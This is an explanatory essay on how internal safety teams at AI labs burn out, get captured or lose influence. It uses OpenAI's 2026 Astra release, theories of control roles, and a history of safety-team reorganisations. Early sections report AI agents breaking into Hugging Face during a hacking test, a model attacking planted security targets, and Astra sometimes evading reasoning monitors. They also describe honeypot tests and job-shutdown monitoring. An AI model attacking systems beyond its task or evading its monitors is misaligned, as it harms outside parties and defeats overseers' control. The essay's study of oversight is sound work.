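# Why internal safety teams at AI labs burn out, get captured or lose influence

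## Who the safety staff are and three ways their work can fail

Safety staff are the employees of an AI lab whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm its models could do. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models) and earn money by releasing them. Part of the safety staff's job is therefore to find reasons to delay, change or drop products their employer wants to sell.

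Older industries also have control roles, which are jobs that check or restrain the employer. Internal auditors, compliance officers, bank risk officers and the engineers who must approve a spacecraft before it flies all hold them. People in these roles can burn out, drift towards management's view of the risks against the evidence, or keep their jobs and opinions while their findings stop making any difference. AI companies and their critics, many of whom are former employees, disagree about how often this happens at AI labs.

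### What safety staff do

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a convenient example because the company published a fair amount about the pre-release checks.

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend, and they build tests of whether it does. One test for Astra came from an accident that summer, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Staff then took the hardest tasks from that test and planted tempting targets in the security systems around them, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never attacked them.

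Capability testers study how a model could help someone cause serious harm. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new set of tasks from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on those tasks, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

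Other staff build safeguards against misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run software that flags suspicious conversations, and attack their own product to find weaknesses. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Responsible-AI and policy staff deal with everyday harms, such as bias, invasions of privacy or bad advice to teenagers, and write the rules on what customers may do. Their findings often carry less weight in formal procedures. OpenAI's main procedure for dangerous models covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from that procedure because it did not fit the definition, and left it to usage rules and investigations.

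### From a test result to a release

That procedure is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It is a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Staff test each new frontier model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. If the model has crossed either threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards stand in the way, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The CEO, or someone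 the CEO picks, makes the decision. A committee of the board can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

Nearly all of this is advice. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". The group has the last word on some smaller matters, such as whether an unclear case falls under the framework. But stop authority over a release, meaning the formal right to halt it, belongs to the CEO and the board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, contains a firmer-sounding rule that prohibits deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It refers to the same procedure for the details of who decides.

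By the night of 6 August 2026, test results and expert assessments had persuaded OpenAI that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks for its model Astra. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, set up monitoring of everything the model did as an agent, and held back a large training run until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, and declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra two days later, four weeks after the initial warning, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

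It's arguable whether OpenAI followed its own rules. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified the safeguards that level requires. OpenAI described new controls and a pause for activities that did not yet meet them, which may or may not be what the rule's drafters intended. The drafters had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the new version as still in preparation on 19 August. But the delay was real. eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that the company estimated its new monitoring required about 20% extra computing on the work it monitors.

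Some employees can stop things faster than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring software that pages staff who can shut down an individual job, and certain alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. eWeek also reported that a flagged process stops unless safety and research teams can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The burden of proof for a single job therefore lies with whoever wants to continue it, whereas for a release the CEO weighs the advice.

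Outsiders cannot see who argued for what. OpenAI's posts about Astra use "we" throughout, and the technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), pointed out that the company had not said who made the August decision. The safety staff may have pushed for a delay and won, or the CEO may have wanted one from the start. The published record fits either explanation, and which one is true matters a great deal for judging how much influence the staff have.

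### Burnout, capture and loss of influence

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, cynicism about the work and a sense of achieving little, all caused by the job. Observable signs include long sick leave, short tenures, poor scores on standard questionnaires, and people who no longer bother to raise objections they once would have.

Capture is harder to spot. A reviewer's judgement shifts towards the interests of the people being reviewed, and the reviewer may not be aware of it, so asking them is not much use. One sign is that reviewers grade the same evidence more leniently when a launch is close. Another is that they move a threshold after seeing which side of it the model landed on. A third is that outside experts with the same file consistently reach harsher verdicts. None of these signs is conclusive, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

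The Astra release illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI catches bad behaviour partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and it disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this method was less reliable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors, but OpenAI released it anyway. A suspicious reader might call that capture. OpenAI's defence was that the evasion came mostly in tests where staff had told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That argument is respectable, but a captured committee would make roughly the same one. Only the internal reasoning behind the release could show whether the committee was captured.

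Loss of influence means that safety staff keep their jobs and views, but their findings stop changing decisions. Management sets the launch date before the tests finish, or overrules recommendations without writing down why. The team's computing budget shrinks, and its members hear about decisions afterwards. These signs, too, often have an innocent explanation. In 2025 The Decoder, an AI news site, noted reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4, which would look like a typical sign of lost influence. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness work there, credited automation with helping the company strike "a good balance". If software really does in a day what used to take people a month, the shorter review is no less thorough. It is also hard to judge a team that never blocks anything, because it may be powerless, or engineers may be fixing problems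 early because they know the team will look.

Burnout, capture and loss of influence can each happen without the others. A tester may burn out from long hours even if every warning leads to a fix. A captured reviewer may be cheerful, well paid and constantly consulted, because management has good reason to consult that person. A team can also be ignored even when its members are healthy and their judgments are right.

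The three failures can plausibly cause or worsen each other too. Staff who find that nothing they write changes anything may grow cynical, and the most worried may leave first. When people with certain views leave more often, the team's outlook changes. This is called selective attrition, and it can make a team look captured even though no one still on it has changed their mind. Tired reviewers may also accept the product team's account of a problem because checking it would take another weekend. And once a team approves everything, managers may stop waiting for its opinion.

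### What a resignation or a reorganisation shows

People leave safety jobs for the same reasons that they leave other jobs. Rival labs offer more money or a more interesting problem. Some think they can do more from a university, a government or a campaign group. TNW's account of OpenAI in 2026 describes the departure of the head of safety, but also those of the chief revenue officer and a former finance chief. Business Insider had counted twelve executives leaving that year by August. Interpreting the head of safety's exit would require knowing whether safety staff were leaving faster than everybody else, and what reasons they gave.

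Reorganisations are just as ambiguous. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, though both agreed that specialists within the company now handled the different risks. The case for such a change, as TNW set it out, is that a central safety team's warnings can be filed and ignored, while people who work next to the engineers may catch a problem when it is still easy to fix. The worry is that these people then answer to the managers whose launch they might delay, and that nobody sees all the risks together. To judge the change, it would help to know what happened to the staff's reporting line (the person or body to whom a role answers, and who sets its pay, budget and tenure) and whether findings changed decisions as often after the move as before.

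### The older control roles

Evidence from AI labs alone is thin, so we also look at people who have done similar work for longer. A compliance officer checks that a company obeys the law and its own rules. A chief risk officer, a role most familiar from banks, monitors how much risk the whole firm is taking. An engineering safety authority is a group of engineers, separate from a project's managers, who must approve the project before it flies or starts up. Internal auditors examine whether all the other controls work.

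The standard way to arrange such roles is the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The institute revised its guidance in July 2026 but kept the core of the model, which Mims (2026) summarises in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Managers who run the business form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them form the second line, where the Chartered IIA, the British institute, puts compliance and risk management. Internal audit is the third line. It makes no management decisions and reports to the board, so that it is harder for the managers it examines to pressure it.

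Lab safety staff mostly belong in the second line, though engineers who build safeguards into a product are closer to the first. Second-line functions support management and usually do not run the company, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI's advisory group cannot veto the CEO. The more striking gap is in the third line. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking AI labs' governance as a whole, or whether the labs complied with their own safety frameworks. Outside specialists mostly tested particular models and safeguards.

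The comparison with auditors is weak, first, because auditors have agreed standards to cite and safety staff have few. A safety researcher who thinks a test is inadequate is therefore often offering a professional opinion, where an accountant could cite a rule. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found substantial differences between companies' policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats a full safety case, the kind of structured argument that aviation and nuclear engineers use to show that risks are tolerable, as an aspiration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a lab invites outside assessors to look at confidential material, it can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

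AI labs and their safety researchers also have no licence to lose. A bank needs a licence to operate, and an accountant who signs false accounts can be struck off the professional register. A safety researcher under pressure from a manager therefore can't refuse by saying they would lose their licence.

Speed is another difference. Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release about every 110 days, so an auditor on a yearly cycle would review a lab only once every three releases or so. They also report a concern about keeping auditors independent in fast-moving companies still run by their founders. Many lab employees also hold shares that could make them rich, and OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing in 2026. A reviewer who argues for delay may therefore be arguing against their own financial interest. Bank risk officers own shares too, but those shares seldom offer the same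 chance of wealth. AI staff do have one advantage in that their skills are scarce and rival labs want to hire them, so threatening to quit gives them some influence.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

News reports, leaked memos and testimony can show that events happened and in what order, but they are poor evidence of how often such events happen. Reporters rarely cover safety reviews that go smoothly, and the people who talk tend to either have a grievance or speak for the company.

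Surveys are better for measuring how common a problem is, because many people answer the same questions. They can show, for instance, that staff who feel ignored are also more exhausted. A single survey can't show which came first, and it will miss capture almost entirely, because captured people don't know to report it. Long interviews are better for explaining how one thing led to another, but only for the few dozen people who agreed to talk.

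Experiments are the best way to establish cause and effect. Researchers can give auditors identical accounts and tell a random half that the client is paying them. If the two groups' verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the payment caused the difference. But the case is invented, the exercise lasts only an hour, and no participant's mortgage or friendship with a colleague depends on the answer.

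Company records cover years of actual financial decisions at hundreds of firms. A researcher can use them to check whether banks with a powerful risk officer lost less in a crisis. But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the researcher could credit the officer for caution the bank already had. AI labs are too few, and mostly too private, for a study like this.

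Accident investigators often have access to emails and witnesses that outside researchers would never see, but they start from a disaster. An ignored warning looks damning afterwards, yet people may have ignored a dozen similar warnings before launches that went fine, and nobody investigates those.

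## Theories of burnout, capture and lost influence in control roles

Psychologists, economists and sociologists have spent decades explaining why nurses, bank regulators and accountants burn out, get captured or lose influence. Their theories overlap a good deal, and nearly all of them can explain afterwards why a safety researcher who objected to a launch quit a month after it went ahead. But they predict different outcomes when the circumstances change slightly, such as the same launch under a different boss or with a different pay package, so evidence from such cases can distinguish between them.

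### Why safety staff might burn out

Robert Kahn and colleagues argued in 1964 that employees suffer when the people around them expect incompatible things (role conflict) or when nobody tells them clearly what their job requires (role ambiguity). A safety reviewer at an AI lab could easily face both. For example, the head of product might want an answer by Thursday while the company's published framework calls for thorough testing, and there may be no agreed standard for what counts as thorough.

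Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970) built the questionnaire that most later researchers used, and managers' answers to it showed that role conflict and role ambiguity were separate problems. A well-written job description should resolve ambiguity, but a reviewer with clear orders to protect the public and never delay a launch still can't obey both. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, pooled 96 articles and found that role conflict had a correlation of 0.43 with tension but only −0.11 with performance as other people rated it, so a manager might not notice the strain. Most of those studies surveyed people only once, so they can't establish cause and effect. A better test would be to give safety reviewers one boss and one clear priority, keep their hours unchanged, and measure their exhaustion over the following months. If it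 did not fall, role conflict was probably not the cause.

The psychologist Christina Maslach's account focuses more on the order in which burnout develops. *Job Burnout* (Maslach, Schaufeli and Leiter, 2001) describes exhaustion as coming first, followed by cynicism as tired people protect themselves by caring less. The feeling of achieving nothing sometimes follows from exhaustion and cynicism and sometimes develops alongside them, especially when people lack the resources to do the job. The review lists six kinds of mismatch between a person and a job that can lead to burnout, and two of them seem close to the conditions of safety work. One is having more responsibility than authority. The other is a conflict of values, for instance when a company's practice falls short of its lofty mission statement.

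The same review compares five occupations in the United States and the Netherlands. Police officers and prison guards, whose work is the closest of the five to a control role, were comparatively cynical and felt ineffective, but were not very exhausted. This may be partly because many of them are men, who tend to score higher on cynicism. Even so, the result suggests that looking only for exhaustion could miss burnout among safety staff. It also suggests that Maslach's sequence, which starts with exhaustion, could fail for safety researchers if they turned cynical straight after management overruled them, while still rested.

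*The job demands-resources model of burnout* (Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues, 2001) divides working conditions into demands, such as time pressure, and resources, such as support, feedback and a say in decisions. Heavy demands mainly lead to exhaustion, while a lack of resources mainly leads to disengagement. The study found this pattern among 374 workers in human services, industry and transport, using ratings of the work from both observers and the workers themselves. Resources may also cushion the effect of demands. In 2001, Maslach and colleagues found mixed evidence for this, at least for social support, but a 2017 review, *Job demands-resources theory*, reports evidence that various resources have this effect.

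Under this model, a safety team could work very long hours before a launch and stay committed because its findings matter. Another team could work normal hours and stop caring because nobody reads its reports. Hiring more testers would help the first team, but the second needs people to listen to its findings. It would count against the model if staff with a real say in releases were just as disengaged as staff who worked the same hours but had no say.

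Moral distress is narrower. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term in 1984 for nurses who knew the right thing to do but whose institutions made it nearly impossible to do it. It overlaps with role conflict. QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, from a US centre that studies the child welfare workforce, counts a clash between an employee's role and values as one form of role conflict. But reducing the conflict between demands can make moral distress worse. Suppose a manager tells a reviewer that their objection has been recorded but the launch date takes priority. The reviewer now has one clear instruction, which should reduce the conflict between demands, but it increases the moral distress if the reviewer is convinced that the launch is dangerous. Moral distress would be the wrong explanation if people who doubted their own objection suffered just as much after losing the argument as people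 who were sure.

Bianchi and Schonfeld (2024), in *Beliefs about burnout*, dispute the assumption behind most of this work that jobs are the main cause of burnout. They rely on two large reviews of studies that followed people over time. The larger review covered 48 studies and 26,319 participants, and found that stressors such as workload, time pressure and role conflict had only small effects on later burnout. The evidence that burnout predicts later stress at work was stronger than the evidence for the reverse. A person who is already worn out may fall behind, quarrel with colleagues, or find the same job harder. Other possible causes of burnout include personality, troubles at home and sleep disorders.

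Defenders can reply that the studies measured stress badly or at the wrong intervals. Bianchi and Schonfeld accept that measurement matters but want evidence that better measurement would produce large effects. A stressor could also have small effects on average and large ones in an unusual job, but someone would have to show that for safety staff. Until then, a safety researcher's burnout is weak evidence that the lab caused it. Headline burnout figures are also suspect because they can depend heavily on the definition. In one national study of nearly 7,000 surgical trainees, cited by Bianchi and Schonfeld, the burnout rate ranged from 3% to 91% depending on the definition used.

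### Why reviewers come to agree with the people they review

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise, but millions of people who each lose a little usually don't. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) lists ways this can happen without bribes. An agency may depend on the firms for funding, the firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, or a regulator may hope for a better-paid job in the industry.

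The same imbalance exists inside a lab. The people who gain from a launch are identifiable colleagues with bonuses and shares, and the reviewer usually has shares too. The people a model might harm are scattered and don't know that a decision is coming. If material interest drives capture, reviewers with the largest shareholdings should be the most lenient, and a reviewer who moves to a salary with no link to the company's value should become stricter. If nothing changed after such a move, it would be hard to attribute the reviewer's leniency to shares.

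Kwak doubts that money alone explains why US regulators adopted one bank-friendly policy after another before the 2008 financial crisis, since many of them seem to have sincerely believed that freer markets helped the public. Kwak's explanation is cultural capture, in which people adopt the views of those they identify with, look up to or know personally. The supporting studies come from settings unrelated to regulation. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to "stars" who had supposedly done well in a trivia quiz. In a third, supermarket cashiers worked faster when a fast colleague who often shared their shifts sat behind them and could see them.

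Financial regulators faced most of these pressures. Regulators and bankers moved between the same jobs, bankers were rich and glamorous, and famous economists endorsed mathematical models of risk that some regulators may not have understood. Kwak argues that people rely on such signals most when a question is complex and the evidence is unclear. Much AI safety testing fits that description. One of the company's most admired scientists may tell a junior reviewer that an alarming result is just an artefact of the test, and the reviewer may have no quick way to check.

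In a counterexample from Kwak's own chapter, the US Environmental Protection Agency seems to resist capture better than the banking agencies did, perhaps because the people who apply to work there already want to protect the environment. Lab safety staff also choose the job for its mission, but like the bank regulators, they spend their days with the people they oversee. We can't tell from the theory alone which influence is stronger. But it does imply that, with pay held constant, a reviewer who has spent years beside a product team should judge the same evidence more leniently than a newcomer would, and should become stricter after moving to another team. If the verdicts were identical, that would be evidence against the theory.

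Cultural capture is difficult to prove without a planned comparison like that, as Kwak concedes in a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). The post presents an internal email from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as clear evidence of it. The SEC was investigating Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called ABACUS, and James Kidney, one of its lawyers, wanted to pursue senior executives. In the email, Reid Muoio, who led the team on such cases, described defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". However, Kwak also allows that the SEC might have lost the broader case in court, so even with the email it is unclear whether sympathy decided the matter.

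A third group of researchers thinks that the bias can arise without greed or friendship with bankers. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, argue that even honest and meticulous auditors unintentionally distort the numbers, because much of accounting requires judgement and auditors have close relationships with their clients. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that companies hire, pay and can fire the auditors who are supposed to protect shareholders. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" because the professionals often don't realise how far it has gone.

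This could happen in a safety review. A model fails a test, and the reviewer, who wants the launch to go well, spends two days looking for a fault in the test and finds one. When the model passes the second run, the reviewer doesn't check that result as closely. Both decisions are defensible, and the reviewer believes the result.

This theory differs from Stigler's in holding that people believe their own biased verdicts. Someone who knowingly shades a verdict for money should give a straight answer in private, or when honesty pays better, but someone who sincerely believes the verdict should not change it. In an experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), private judgements did match the biased public ones. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein accordingly told the SEC to eliminate conflicts of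 interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions. That would be hard for an AI lab, whose safety staff are employees and can't stop depending on their employer. But if training or penalties brought conflicted reviewers' verdicts into line with those of reviewers who had nothing at stake, the bias would be more correctable than these researchers think.

### Why findings stop changing decisions

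Safety staff can be alert and independent-minded and still have no effect. One reason is decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. Organisations set up departments and procedures partly because outsiders expect them and because they make the organisation look legitimate. When the procedures get in the way of daily work, managers leave them in place and let the work carry on separately.

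In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished between an organisation failing to follow its policy and following the policy without coming close to its goal. In the first case, a lab might promise tests before release and then fix a date that leaves no time for them. In the second, a safety team might run every test in the framework on time, while the tests fail to measure the danger that matters. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and an inspector who checked only whether the team had followed the procedure would find nothing wrong.

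If the decoupling theory is right, labs will add safety committees and frameworks when regulators, customers or journalists start asking for them, but their release decisions will change little. Evidence that a lab delayed or changed more releases after adopting a framework, including releases that outsiders never heard about, would contradict the theory.

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, shows how a control group can stay in place but lose influence when the firm changes which work it values. Andersen's founder once refused a client's demand, saying he would not give in "for all the money in the city of Chicago". But Moore and Loewenstein (2004) recount that the firm's Professional Standards Group gradually lost influence as the firm's salesmen gained it, and that new hires learned to think of Andersen as a business partner to its clients.

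Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this kind of shift into mathematics. Suppose an engineer divides working time between *p* hours on shipping products and *s* hours on safety. The employer can measure shipped output, *x*, which equals *p* plus some random noise, but has no measure of the safety work. The engineer's pay is

*w = b + a·x*

where *b* is a fixed salary and *a* is the bonus for each unit of measured output. Work has a personal cost, *C(p + s)*, that depends only on the total number of hours. The model assumes that people like working up to a point. Call that point *T* hours, where an additional hour neither pleases nor bothers the engineer, so that *C′(T) = 0*. After that each extra hour is more unpleasant than the last.

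One more hour of shipping is then worth *a − C′(p + s)* to the engineer, and one more hour of safety work is worth *−C′(p + s)*, so an hour of shipping is always worth *a* more. If the bonus *a* is positive, the engineer does no safety work (*s* = 0) and keeps shipping until *C′(p) = a*. If the bonus is zero, the engineer works *T* hours and is willing to divide them however the employer wishes.

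Let *B(p, s)* be the value of the work to the employer, and suppose that products shipped with no safety work are worth nothing, so *B(p, 0) = 0*. Any positive bonus then leaves the employer with nothing of value, while a fixed salary gives *B(p, T − p)*, which is positive. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if shipped output can be measured fairly well and the engineer doesn't mind risky pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this result for a home builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot. They also discuss teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on pupils' test scores.

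The result depends on two assumptions that people at AI labs might dispute. The first is that the employer suffers if safety work stops. Much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on outsiders, and a company that bore little of it might benefit from paying staff a bonus for shipping. The bonus would then be sensible for the company but bad for everyone else, and redesigning pay would not fix the problem unless the company had to bear more of the harm.

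The second assumption is that the two tasks compete for the same hours. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus is positive or negative according to the sign of

*B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂*

Here *B₁* and *B₂* are what one more hour of shipping and one more hour of safety work are worth to the employer. *C₁₂* is how much harder an extra hour on one task gets as the engineer does more of the other, and *C₂₂* is how much harder an extra hour of safety work gets as the engineer does more of it. When the tasks compete, *C₁₂* is positive and the bonus for shipping should shrink. But safety work can also make shipping easier, since catching a fault early may save weeks of repairs later. In that case *C₁₂* is negative, and a bonus for shipping encourages safety work too. People who argue that safe products are also better products are in effect claiming that *C₁₂* is negative. This may well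 be true when the safety problem is a model that gives customers wrong answers, but it seems less likely when the problem is a rare catastrophe that no customer ever sees.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy is to split the jobs. The employer gives one person the measurable tasks and a strong bonus, and gives someone else the tasks that are hard to measure and steadier pay. This is a good economic argument for a separate safety team, but it doesn't solve the whole problem, because the career of the person who manages both teams may depend on launches. The paper's other remedy is to restrict the competing activity when it is impossible to reward the neglected one. A lab does this when it requires tests to be complete before any model ships.

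One could test the model by comparing engineers in similar jobs. If the model is right, those whose promotion depends on launches will do less safety work than the others, and the gap will be widest for work that nobody tracks. If they did just as much untracked safety work as the others, professional pride or conscience, which the model leaves out, would be motivating them.

Measuring results instead of hours may not solve the problem, because nobody can point to a harm that safety work prevented. The delay that prevented it is easy to see, since it has a date, a cost and annoyed customers. Harvard Magazine's *Making Organizations Moral* gives an example from Max Bazerman, one of the researchers who studied auditors. Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, officials on the US East Coast restricted highways to emergency crews because earlier storms had trapped hundreds of drivers, and nobody noticed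 that drivers were not trapped this time.

Those officials could at least point to the earlier storms. A team that delays a new kind of model often has nothing to compare it with, so its record consists of delays, without evidence that they prevented harm. Even a manager who judged that record fairly might cut the team's budget. If this is why safety teams lose influence, they should gain staff and authority after a public accident and lose them in years without one, whatever the quality of their work. A lab that expanded its team because of worrying test results, without an accident, would be an exception worth studying.

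### Leaving, speaking up and staying

Economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) connects these failures. Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to try voice first.

A safety researcher who writes a critical report is using voice. If the report changes nothing, writing another seems less worthwhile. The researcher may then leave, or grow cynical and stay without objecting, which looks like capture from the outside.

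Rival job offers give AI safety staff some influence, but they also make it easier to leave. Hirschman warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and these people would also have complained the loudest.

An organization can keep its dissenters and still not listen to them. Hirschman described how President Johnson's administration let officials who doubted the Vietnam War argue their case as its resident skeptics. This eased their consciences, but everyone knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. A safety team with a standing slot in every launch meeting risks being discounted in the same way.

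Selective attrition can quickly change the balance of opinion on a team, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 10 people on a hypothetical team of 30 strongly dissent from the company's approach to risk. The dissenters leave at a rate of 40% a year, the other 20 leave at 10%, and the company doesn't replace anyone. After two years, an average of 10 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6 dissenters and 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2 of the others remain. The dissenters' share has fallen from 33% to about 18%.

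If the company picks three reviewers at random from the original team, the chance that at least one is a dissenter is about 72%, but two years later it is about half. Even if the company fills every vacancy at the end of each year and a third of the recruits are dissenters, dissenters' share of the team falls to 22% after two years and eventually settles at about 11%.

The result in this example depends entirely on the assumed leaving rates, and the real ones could be the reverse. Hirschman noted that some people stay in an organisation they disapprove of because they fear it would get worse without them. A researcher who thinks the risks are enormous has an obvious reason to think the same way.

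Following the same individuals over time would help to separate attrition from capture, by showing whether a team became more lenient because stricter members left or because those who stayed began to grade evidence more leniently. Surveys of burnout have a related weakness, which Maslach and colleagues call survival bias. People who burn out early tend to quit, so surveying those who remain makes the job look healthier than it is.

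### Independence and access

The dispute over OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation was about a choice any lab faces, whether to embed its safety team or keep it separate. An embedded team catches problems early but often answers to the managers it might delay. A separate team finds it easier to say no because its boss has less to lose, but it may learn about a problem only in the week of the launch, from a summary written by people who want approval.

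Regulators who work closely with a bank can come to identify with it. Regulators of the largest US banks usually station a group of examiners inside the bank. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a bank by staff setting up the new consumer protection agency. A bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

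Neither an embedded safety team nor a separate one is automatically better, as an invented example shows. Suppose an embedded team learns of 90% of serious problems in time to act but formally raises only half of them, while a separate team learns of half in time and raises 90% of them. Both raise 45% of the serious problems. If the separate team could read the engineers' test results and internal discussions, and so learned of 70% in time, it would raise 63%. Access rights could therefore be worth as much to an independent team as any further independence. The example does not account for how easy a problem is to fix when someone raises it, which favours the embedded team.

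Labs can also mix the two, for instance by seating reviewers with the engineers but letting a board committee set their pay and decide whether they keep their jobs. How well this would work depends on which theory of capture is right. If reviewers go easy on a launch because the product manager controls their bonus, the new reporting line should be enough to make them stricter. If they go easy because they like and admire the people at the next desk, it would change little, and the lab would have to rotate its reviewers between teams or have outsiders check a sample of their verdicts.

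## Case record: what happened to safety teams at AI labs

When a lab chooses between a separate safety team and an embedded one, it usually already has a separate team, which it closes, and the members leave or move into research or product groups. Managers then describe the change as integration, while critics call it abandonment. The internal documents that might settle that disagreement rarely become public, but reporters and the companies have disclosed a good deal about the teams' dates and sizes and where their work went.

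### Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2020 to 2023

Google's Ethical AI team studied the social harms of AI systems. In November 2020, Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the team, to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, or at least remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for complying. In early December, Google treated this as a resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired. In February 2021, the company fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct.

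Google kept the team, though, and put Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president, in charge of all its responsible-AI research. Croak said in May 2021 that the group would double to about 200 people. But the team had just lost both its leaders, one of them in a dispute about publishing research, so headcount alone would be a misleading measure of how AI ethics fared at Google that year.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. A vice-president told staff at the time that the work was moving into the product teams and that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft laid off the last members in March 2023, during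 a round of 10,000 job cuts. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, but lost some of the people who had been turning those rules into product changes.

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team, which it had had since 2019, and moving most of the members to its generative AI group. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. But Business Insider had already reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could act. If so, the team had lost its influence well before Meta closed it.

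### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff so often that a table helps.

| Date | What OpenAI changed | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Replaced its trust and safety division | Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness |
| May 2024 | Closed Superalignment (about 25 people) | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | Closed AGI Readiness | Other teams, partly the chief economist's |
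| April 2025 | Said Preparedness work now sat in several teams | Governance went to the Safety Advisory Group |
| Early 2026 | Closed Mission Alignment (7 people) | Other teams |
| July 2026 | Put safety teams under the head of research | A new vice-president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Divided Preparedness by subject; denies closing it | Research leads under the head of safety |

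In 2023, OpenAI divided the job of running trust and safety among three teams because it had given up looking for a new head after the previous one stepped down. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short item from The Verge, Safety Systems would handle the safe release of models, Preparedness would assess their risks, and Superalignment would work on future systems more intelligent than people.

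### Superalignment and its 20% of compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing time on specialised chips. Every research group at a lab needs it and there is never enough, so a team's share is probably a better measure of its standing than its headcount.

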